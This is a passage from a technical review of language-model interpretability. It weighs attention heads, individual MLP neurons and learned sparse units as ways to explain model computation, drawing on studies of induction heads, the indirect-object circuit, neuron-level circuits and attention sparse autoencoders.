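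Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights for the two circuits the account requires: an OV circuit that raises the logit of whichever token it copies, and a QK circuit that gives high scores to matching tokens by working through the previous-token head. The induction heads stood out from other heads on both measures. After correcting a software error, the researchers found that the mechanism was slightly more complicated, because two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

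In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They defined in-context learning as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and found a short early period in which induction heads formed and most of this ability appeared. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the ability improved at that time too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the ability. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

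In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that which heads matter depends on how in-context learning is defined. Many researchers use the term for learning a task from examples in the prompt, such as giving "small" after "hot: cold, tall: short, big:". Some heads, called function-vector heads, seem to carry a representation of the task. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer made sense. They then replaced one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

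Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In those above a billion, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced it severely. Earlier experiments had probably overstated the importance of induction heads, because some heads score highly on the tests for both types. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads still mattered more in models of at least 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with size. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training. Their results therefore overturn a claim about which heads matter, but the important components they found were still attention heads.

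The account of literal copying has held up better. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads on a test with 128-token sequences. Models with a separate built-in copying mechanism had only 4, and copied better. Most of the induction heads in ordinary models apparently develop during training to do copying that another component could do instead.

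Copying may still need more than heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head from a model of 70 million parameters lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP layer beside it lowered the score by 2.16. An MLP layer is much larger than one head, so the comparison is uneven, but it suggests that the MLP neurons contribute.

### The indirect object circuit

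Induction heads complete a simple pattern. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a more natural behaviour from start to finish. They gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In 99.3% of such sentences, the model gives the name that appears once, here "Mary", a higher probability than the repeated name.

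They traced the cause with a method called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then inserted one head's output from the second run into the first, but only along a chosen path, such as the direct path to the logits or the path into another head's queries. A large change meant the head mattered through that path. They first looked for the heads that affect the output directly, then for the heads that affect those, and so on backwards through the model.

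The result was a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

| Class | Where it attends in the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | From "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
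| Subject-inhibition heads | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | From the final "to" to one or both names | Copy a name if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues checked the roles individually. For example, to test whether the three name movers copy names, they passed names through the heads' OV circuits. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

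The circuit also led to the prediction that if the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model favored the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, it did so in only 0.4%. They admit that someone could have found the weakness without the circuit.

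To test the whole circuit, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with unrelated names. The remaining 26 heads preserved 87% of the difference between the two names' logits. But when they removed all three name movers from the full model, the difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They also removed the same sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model, to see whether the two changed in the same way. They did for randomly chosen sets, approximately, but a search for bad cases found sets for which the gap between the two was as large as 87% of the original difference. The model can therefore use more than these 26 heads for this task.

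Later work confirms that the circuit is incomplete. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the circuit's choices with GPT-2's, separately for sentences that GPT-2 gets right and wrong. The circuit matched 99.5% of GPT-2's correct choices but only 15% of its errors. They then searched for missing heads and added 63 head-position pairs. On new sentences, the expanded circuit matched 75% of GPT-2's errors, up from 14%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size did worse.

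Zhang, Geng and colleagues' result counts more against the circuit than against heads as the unit of interpretation. A short list of heads explained the typical case but not the exceptions, and other heads accounted for most of what was missing. However, neither team intervened on individual neurons. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout, and found in early experiments that the model could not do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

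### Successor heads and recurrence across models

If heads of the same kind recur, researchers should find them by applying one test to many models. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, did this for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "2" into "3". Their test uses only the weights. For a token t, they calculate

logits = W_U W_O W_V MLP₀(W_E t)

where W_E t is the token's embedding, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer, W_O W_V is the head's OV circuit, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The formula gives the head's direct effect on each possible next token if it attends only to t. For "Monday", the head passes if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. A successor head is one that passes for more than half of a list of numbers, days, months, letters and similar tokens.

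Gould and colleagues found successor heads, which supply the next item in a series, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. On ordinary text, supplying the next item accounted for 38% of the total benefit to prediction from the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B. That head also did other things, such as completing acronyms.

More recent studies suggest that similar heads recur across models. *Reading Without a Reader* reports an induction head in each of eight small models, with scores of at least 0.869, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares heads that attend to the previous token across training runs of four Pythia sizes. These heads form earlier and attend more strongly in larger models, and they develop most similarly across runs of the same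 size.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "universal heads" in the first two layers of every Llama model tested and of two Qwen models. Removing them damages performance on almost every task and often makes the model repeat itself. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) finds similar maps of specialised heads in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Similarity within a family is weaker evidence because developers often make smaller models by pruning larger ones or training new ones to imitate them, which may pass on the same heads.

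The heads that recur across models mostly belong to a short list of types, and the same type can matter more in one model than in another. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector and induction heads were about equally important for learning from examples in their smallest model, but not in larger ones. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. A researcher can therefore expect to find induction heads in a new model, but cannot assume that a whole circuit will carry over.

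### Attention patterns as programs

Each of these studies covers a few heads, which researchers noticed because the heads did something recognisable. Hayes and colleagues tried to describe the attention pattern of every head in four models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama, Llama 3.2 3B and BERT, an older model that attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

Hayes and colleagues recorded each head's attention weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They gave another language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4, a summary that emphasised the largest 2.5% of weights. The model then wrote a Python program that takes a sentence and returns a table of attention weights. The program could use standard tools for grammatical analysis, so a rule might involve a word's part of speech as well as its position. The researchers showed the model where its program had done best and worst,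 asked for one revision, and kept the better version. The work cost about $150 and produced 1,664 programs, one for each head.

They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention pattern:

overlap = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)

Here A_ij is the real weight from position i to position j, Â_ij is the program's weight, and the sums run over all pairs of positions. Suppose that at one position the real weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the program puts all its weight on the first token. Taking the smaller of the two weights for each token gives a sum of 0.8, and taking the larger gives 1.2. The overlap is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match.

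The best program for each head had a mean overlap of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama 3.2 3B. The weights at each position add up to one, so roughly 82%, 85% and 88% of the attention went to the right tokens. BERT's heads were harder to fit. An appendix to the same paper gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama.

Hayes and colleagues tried every program in the library on every head, and for 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, a program written for a different head fitted better. According to the appendix, TinyLlama's heads averaged only 28% with their own programs. They take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. It also means that the language model usually failed to work out a head's rule from its summary, and that the high scores depend on choosing the best of many candidates afterwards.

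Many of the successful programs are also very simple. A substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads attend mainly to the first token, especially in the early layers. If a head always puts 90% of its attention there, a program that attends only to the first token scores 82%, which is above the average for any of the models. Short sentences also raise the scores. Except in BERT, the first token can attend only to itself, so any valid program gets that position exactly right. In an 11-token sentence, that position accounts for about 9% of all the attention weight.

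Overlap alone cannot show that a program captures what matters about a head, so Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads' attention patterns in the models with the programs' output, starting with the best-fitting heads. When they replaced a quarter of the heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so a 16% rise would take a perplexity of 10 to 11.6.

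In GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing the same heads with programs did, at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two methods did equally well until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the heads the programs fit best in TinyLlama mostly attend to the first token and contribute almost nothing, so the programs do better than deletion only on heads replaced later.

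The perplexity test used the same kind of simple stories that the programs came from. Hayes and colleagues also ran six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, and found no significant loss with 30 to 40% of heads replaced. But on these tests, deleting heads was nearly as harmless as replacing them until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone, so their inference that the programs almost completely capture what the replaced heads do is too strong.

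The programs also don't cover the OV circuit, so the original weights still determine what each head copies. Two heads with the same attention pattern can therefore do quite different things. One of the universal heads in Llama 3.1 8B attends overwhelmingly to the marker that opens the text, much like the removable heads in TinyLlama, yet removing the universal heads disrupts the whole model. Gould and colleagues' test covers what a head would copy but not where it attends. The accounts of induction heads and name movers are more convincing because they cover both.

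### Whether attention patterns explain anything

Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Hayes and colleagues cite two papers from that year on the dispute, *Attention is not Explanation* and *Attention is not not Explanation*. Critics worry that people see a large weight between two words and assume that the first word influenced what the model did with the second.

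Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) restate the objection in *LLMs Explain't*, after trying to use attention to study how models relate words such as "dog" and "Labradoodle". They shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the resulting attention maps still looked linguistically structured. They also found that by the middle layers, the vector at a position had lost much of its resemblance to the original token's embedding. In a late layer, attention from "Labradoodle" to "dog" may therefore connect two vectors that no longer represent those words.

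Both findings are good reasons to distrust explanations based on attention maps. Elhage and colleagues had already accepted much of this in 2021. In their induction example, the map shows attention from the second "Priya" to "Nair", but the head attends there because of the word before "Nair". The previous-token head has put information about "Priya" into the residual stream at "Nair", so the vector there no longer represents "Nair" alone. Someone who looked only at the induction head's pattern would miss the previous-token head.

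Researchers can answer the objection by changing the pattern and measuring the output. When Hayes and colleagues gave only 5 to 10% of heads programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000%, far more than with the right programs. This shows that the patterns affect the output, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret because the categories overlap and a wrong pattern may push a model into states it never normally reaches.

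*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports a more targeted test. Blocking only the induction pattern in a small set of Llama-3-8B's induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing those heads completely. In InternLM2-20B, the two effects were close for the smallest set of heads but further apart for a larger set, so some heads in the larger set probably did other useful things.

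Experiments like these show that a pattern matters for a given behaviour. They do not justify reading influence directly from attention weights, but the case for heads does not depend on doing so. An attention map can suggest a hypothesis about a head, which an intervention can then test.

### What "higher level" can mean

Attention heads are not a higher-level description of neurons, because neurons do not make up heads. A higher-level description often replaces a lower-level one, as when someone uses the temperature and pressure of a gas to predict a good deal about it without tracking the molecules that produce both.

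Heads combine into higher-level units, such as circuits and the virtual attention heads described by Elhage and colleagues. A virtual head arises when one head copies what an earlier head has already moved. If the earlier head attends to the subject of a clause and the later one attends to the previous clause, the pair can fetch the subject of the previous clause. The virtual head has its own attention pattern, which is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its own OV circuit, which is the product of their OV circuits. Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads had little effect in the small model they studied, but expected them to matter more in larger models.

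Heads are higher-level than neurons only in that they are fewer and larger, and their size can be a drawback. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head is unwieldy for a small task, such as passing on whether a text is in the past tense, because it has a whole attention pattern and usually copies 64 or 128 dimensions. They also warn that heads alone explain even less of a model than their share of its parameters suggests, because many heads interact with the MLP layers. Even a successor head needs the first MLP layer to process "Monday" before it can produce "Tuesday".

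## The case for the neuron

An explanation built only from heads doesn't account for what the MLP layers do. Researchers accepted this limit partly because the neurons in those layers seemed impossible to interpret, but work published in 2026 has weakened that reason considerably.

### Why researchers passed over neurons

The best-known unreadable neuron came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. It responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to read. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

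In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls two measurements from 2023 that made such neurons look typical. The first came from a project he had started at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable. In the second, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

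Superposition seemed to explain these results, and it implied that better labels would not help. If a network puts unrelated features in the same neuron only because they rarely occur together, the grouping is arbitrary, and studying it reveals almost nothing about the model. A researcher would first have to untangle the features, for example with a sparse autoencoder. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, lists two further reasons why the field moved away from neurons: representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

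However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents feature A as the activations (1, 1) and feature B as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are perpendicular and the layer has enough dimensions for both. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

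### Circuits built from neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how many neurons and how many learned features a circuit needs. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They paired each sentence with one that called for the other form of the verb. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to choose the neurons and 40 new pairs to test them.

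They chose neurons by a score:

score = (n − n′) × ∂m/∂n

Here n and n′ are a neuron's activations on the two sentences of a pair, and m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. The score estimates how much of the preference for the correct form is due to that neuron.

The derivative changes with the activation, so a common method, integrated gradients, averages it over several values between n′ and n. Arora and colleagues used ten values, each requiring a separate backward pass through the network. They got better results with RelP, which needs only one pass. RelP holds the attention weights, the normalisation scale and part of each neuron's nonlinear function fixed at their values for the sentence. A gated neuron then becomes a product of two readings of the stream, a × b. Multiplying each reading by its derivative and adding the results gives ab + ab, twice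 the correct amount, so RelP halves it.

To test a circuit in the original model, they replaced the activation of every neuron outside it with that neuron's average. They then did the reverse, replacing only the neurons in the circuit. The results give two measures:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

The subscripts indicate which neurons keep their real activations. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 5, and replacing every neuron's activation reduces it to 1. A circuit that gives 4.8 on its own has a faithfulness of 3.8/4, or 0.95. If the neurons outside the circuit give 1.2 on their own, completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

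About 200 neurons came close to perfect scores on both measures, matching circuits of similar size made from sparse autoencoder features. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions as two units, so the 200 include some repeats.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the 4,096 numbers that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream instead of the layer's 14,336 neurons. Each of those numbers mixes contributions from all the neurons. Circuits made from these numbers needed about 100 times as many units. Switching to neurons closed most of the gap with learned features, and RelP closed the rest. Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

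Neurons also capture a model's activations without error, an advantage that these scores do not show. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly, and the error can affect the output without having any interpretation.

The circuits were much less compact when Arora and colleagues also counted connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80% faithfulness. A person could read 200 descriptions in an afternoon but could not follow that many connections.

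They also traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Of the 257 neurons with high scores, the researchers picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. The researchers then scaled the activations of one group at a time, and for five of the six groups the model's answer changed as the descriptions suggested. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state. Because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions, these results can't be generalized to the other 234.

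### One main job per neuron

Cammarata makes a much broader claim, that most neurons in modern language models are readable. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and a negative activation subtracts the neuron's writing vector instead of adding it, so Cammarata examines the two signs separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

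These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so an audit that includes weak activations will find more jobs for it. The audit tool also used only the text before each activation, so it wrongly classed some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated when they came just before the word "boat". Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the score, because a neuron with one clear job at each pole may have two different jobs.

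Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explains why the phrases share a neuron without assuming that they were packed together arbitrarily. But predicting when the neuron will be active still requires knowing the whole chain.

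Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. This simpler description is better than "cats and cars" because it also accounts for the neuron's responses to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit the neuron. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a 30 October revision in which Cammarata clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

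thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's account of a similar case in a frontier language model, where a neuron responded to "pr", to scrambled-looking web addresses and to some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses produced words containing "pr".

The best evidence against arbitrary packing of features into neurons comes from retraining InceptionV1. Cammarata kept its size and training data but added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated features to share them, the smallest versions should have had the most neurons with mixed meanings. Instead, their neurons stood for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds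 of car. This tests superposition directly, though in an image model without attention heads.

As thezvi points out, the 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026 are not directly comparable. Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons appeared to have one main meaning. The model had not changed, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and different criteria, though it is unclear how much comes from each.

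### Objections and further tests

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda considers the definition of a neuron with a single meaning too loose, and thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata had already conceded that the exact percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds, but thinks they matter little compared with why things share a neuron. That is a reasonable reply to the view that neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but it does not help someone who needs to know everything a neuron does.

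Nanda also worries that even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they have the whole picture, Hindustan Times reports. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan when active alongside a neuron for socks. This objection applies equally to attention heads, since a clear description of one head does not reveal what it does in combination with others.

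Other critics doubt that readable neurons bring researchers much closer to understanding a model. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what each part responds to is only a small step towards knowing how the parts work together.

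In November, Goodfire published a companion paper that depends less on judging what counts as a single concept. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time they ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%, which they call modest but is not negligible. As a rough comparison, the formula of Chen and colleagues implies a rise of only 1.8% when a 1.2-billion-parameter model is cut from 32 heads per layer to 8. Many activations also remained. If the same share mattered in Llama 3.1 8B, about 36,000 neurons would be important at each token.

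Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by what caused them and how later components used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used these to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text makes this a fairly easy test. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in their set-up. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

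Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B is active in a passage about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. These passages have nothing obvious in common, but in both the neuron promotes the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). An existing automated description of the neuron, based on what activates it, does not mention "John".

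In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, so their figure is compatible with some of the polysemantic neurons that Nanda has in mind.

They also tested the two other reasons for abandoning neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to different layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were indeed distributed, and the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

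The same researchers tried using neurons for practical safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons need no training of their own, so similar performance counts in their favour.

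### What remains of the case for heads

The difficulty of interpreting neurons, which led Elhage and colleagues to concentrate on heads in 2021, is no longer a good reason to prefer heads. Even if Cammarata's figure of 90% is too high, researchers can now describe many neurons well enough to predict the effect of changing them.

The argument that heads matter because they move information between positions still holds. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues found middle-layer neurons that track whether the subject is singular or plural, active at "secretaries" and "near". At "cars", they found late-layer neurons for the form of the coming verb. Only attention heads can carry the information from one position to the other. The heads ran normally throughout the test, so the circuit of 200 neurons depends on computation in the heads that it does not describe.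 Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running, so their circuit of 26 heads likewise omits the MLP computation it depends on.

The smaller number of heads is also still a reason to prefer them to neurons, though a weaker one. Automated descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B's chat version already exist, so nobody has to interpret them all by hand. But anyone who wants to test units, singly or in combination, still has far more neurons than heads to consider.

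Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of large components (heads and whole MLP layers) with circuits made of single neurons. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice science questions and the indirect object task. They scored units with RelP and with EAP-IG, a method based on integrated gradients. Each task's circuit consisted of the units that scored in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples of that task.

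| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| The same, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers change little between examples or between tasks. Neuron circuits differ between tasks, but the neurons that matter also mostly change from one example to the next within a task. A readable neuron can therefore explain one answer well without helping much to explain other answers to the same kind of question. Hayes and colleagues' complaint that neuron-level explanations generalise poorly still seems to hold, even though neurons have turned out to be readable.

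MLP layers are heavily overrepresented in circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, they are about 4% of the components but make up as much as 41% of a task's circuit. In the two Gemma 2 models, the circuits that EAP-IG found were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP layers. This is partly because an MLP layer is much larger than a head.

Li and Subramani also used EAP-IG to look for components that all six tasks share in Llama 3.2 3B. Of the 17 they found, 14 were MLP layers, half of those in the model, and only 3 were attention heads, out of 672. One of these heads attends mostly to the beginning-of-text token, and the other two attend to whichever tokens are relevant to the task. An account of the heads alone would therefore leave out most of the components that the six tasks share.

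Since MLP layers make up at most 41% of each task's circuit in this model, most of the components outside the shared core must be heads. But there is only weak evidence that MLP layers do the general work and heads do the work specific to each task. Across the models, Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and removed the components that only one of the two used. This generally hurt other tasks at least as much as the task that used those components. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

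It is also uncertain exactly which components belong to these circuits. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by an average of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical). The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

For the indirect object task, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, while removing the circuit of heads and MLP layers did clearly more damage than removing random components of the same kinds. This task mainly requires a model to find a name in the text and copy it, so heads seem well suited to explaining it. The question about Dallas, however, does not contain the word "Texas", and an explanation that listed only heads would leave out the Texas neurons that Arora and colleagues suppressed to change the answer.

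## The case for learned units that cut across heads

Attention heads and neurons come from the architecture, which people design before training. Some researchers think that the parts most worth explaining form during training, and that interpreters have to learn them from the trained model.

Designers divide an attention layer into heads by convention and for efficiency, and nothing in training rewards a model for keeping one job in one head. Later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs. If two heads each add half of a vector that stands for "this text is about football", a later neuron gets the same input as if one head had added the whole vector. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out that neurons, heads and whole layers do not always match single, interpretable computations, and look for a better division in the trained weights.

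The boundaries between heads still matter for attention patterns, since a job that needs two separate patterns at the same position needs two heads. But a head could still do several jobs or share a job with other heads, and all three methods below have produced units that involve more than one head.

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

The simplest method leaves the attention layer as it is and looks for structure in what the heads produce. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, started from each head's result r, the weighted sum of values before W_O expands it to the width of the stream. They joined the results of all the heads in a layer end to end. In GPT-2 small, 12 heads of 64 dimensions give a vector of 768 numbers at each position. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild this vector as

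[r¹; r²; …] = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + error

Each d is a feature's unit-length direction, and each f is that feature's activation, which is never negative and usually zero. The vector b is constant. The autoencoder computes each activation by taking the dot product of the joined vector with a learned reading vector, adding a constant, and replacing any negative result with zero. Training changes only the autoencoder.

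Training a separate autoencoder on each head would have missed features that several heads write together, so Kissane and colleagues used the whole layer. They worked with the results before W_O because every entry then still belongs to a known head, which makes it possible to credit features to heads. They cut a feature's direction into one slice per head and compare the slices' lengths:

head k's share = length of slice k / sum of the lengths of all slices

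Suppose a layer has two heads, and a feature's slices are (0.48, 0.64) and (0.6, 0). Their lengths are 0.8 and 0.6, so the first head gets 57% of the credit and the second 43%.

These shares come from the autoencoder's weights and are the same for every text. To find out which heads activated a feature in one particular text, Kissane and colleagues split the dot product with the reading vector w in the same way:

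w · [r¹; r²; …] = w¹ · r¹ + w² · r² + …

Each r is itself a weighted sum of values, so they can divide the activation further among the earlier tokens.

Many of the resulting features are easy to describe. Some track the immediate context, such as whether the current sentence is a question, and others track the general subject, such as pets. One feature predicts "board" by induction. It is active at the second "black" in "blackboard: shared black", because "board" followed the first one. In a million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found 68 places that fitted this pattern but did not activate the feature. They checked all 68 and found that "board" would have been a poor prediction, often because the text gave more support to a different repetition.

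They measured reconstruction by substituting the autoencoder's version of the vector for the real one and recording the model's loss:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with substitute − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

The 12 layers of GPT-2 small scored between 76% and 99%, with an average of 3 to 21 active features per position. One layer of Gemma 2B scored 75% with 90 active features. The researchers also inspected 30 random features from each layer and judged 80% interpretable in GPT-2 small and 66% in Gemma.

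Loss recovered is a fairly generous measure because its baseline is deleting the layer's output. It also covers one layer at a time, and errors would presumably accumulate if every layer were replaced. A larger limitation is that the features describe only what the heads output. The model's original attention patterns still determine which tokens that information comes from, and the autoencoder doesn't explain those patterns.

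### Replacing the attention layer

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the whole layer, including its attention patterns. Their replacement, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, takes the same input as the original layer. Training minimises the squared difference between its output and the original's. Instead of a few dozen heads, it has thousands of small attention units, which work as follows:

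1. Each unit computes queries, keys and attention weights, as an ordinary head does.
2. Its value at each position is a single number, the dot product of the stream vector with the unit's reading vector.
3. The unit adds up these numbers in proportion to the attention weights, which gives its activation.
4. At each position, the layer keeps the units with the largest activations and drops the rest.
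5. Each remaining unit multiplies its one writing vector by its activation and adds the result to the output.

In symbols, a unit's activation at position i is

z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

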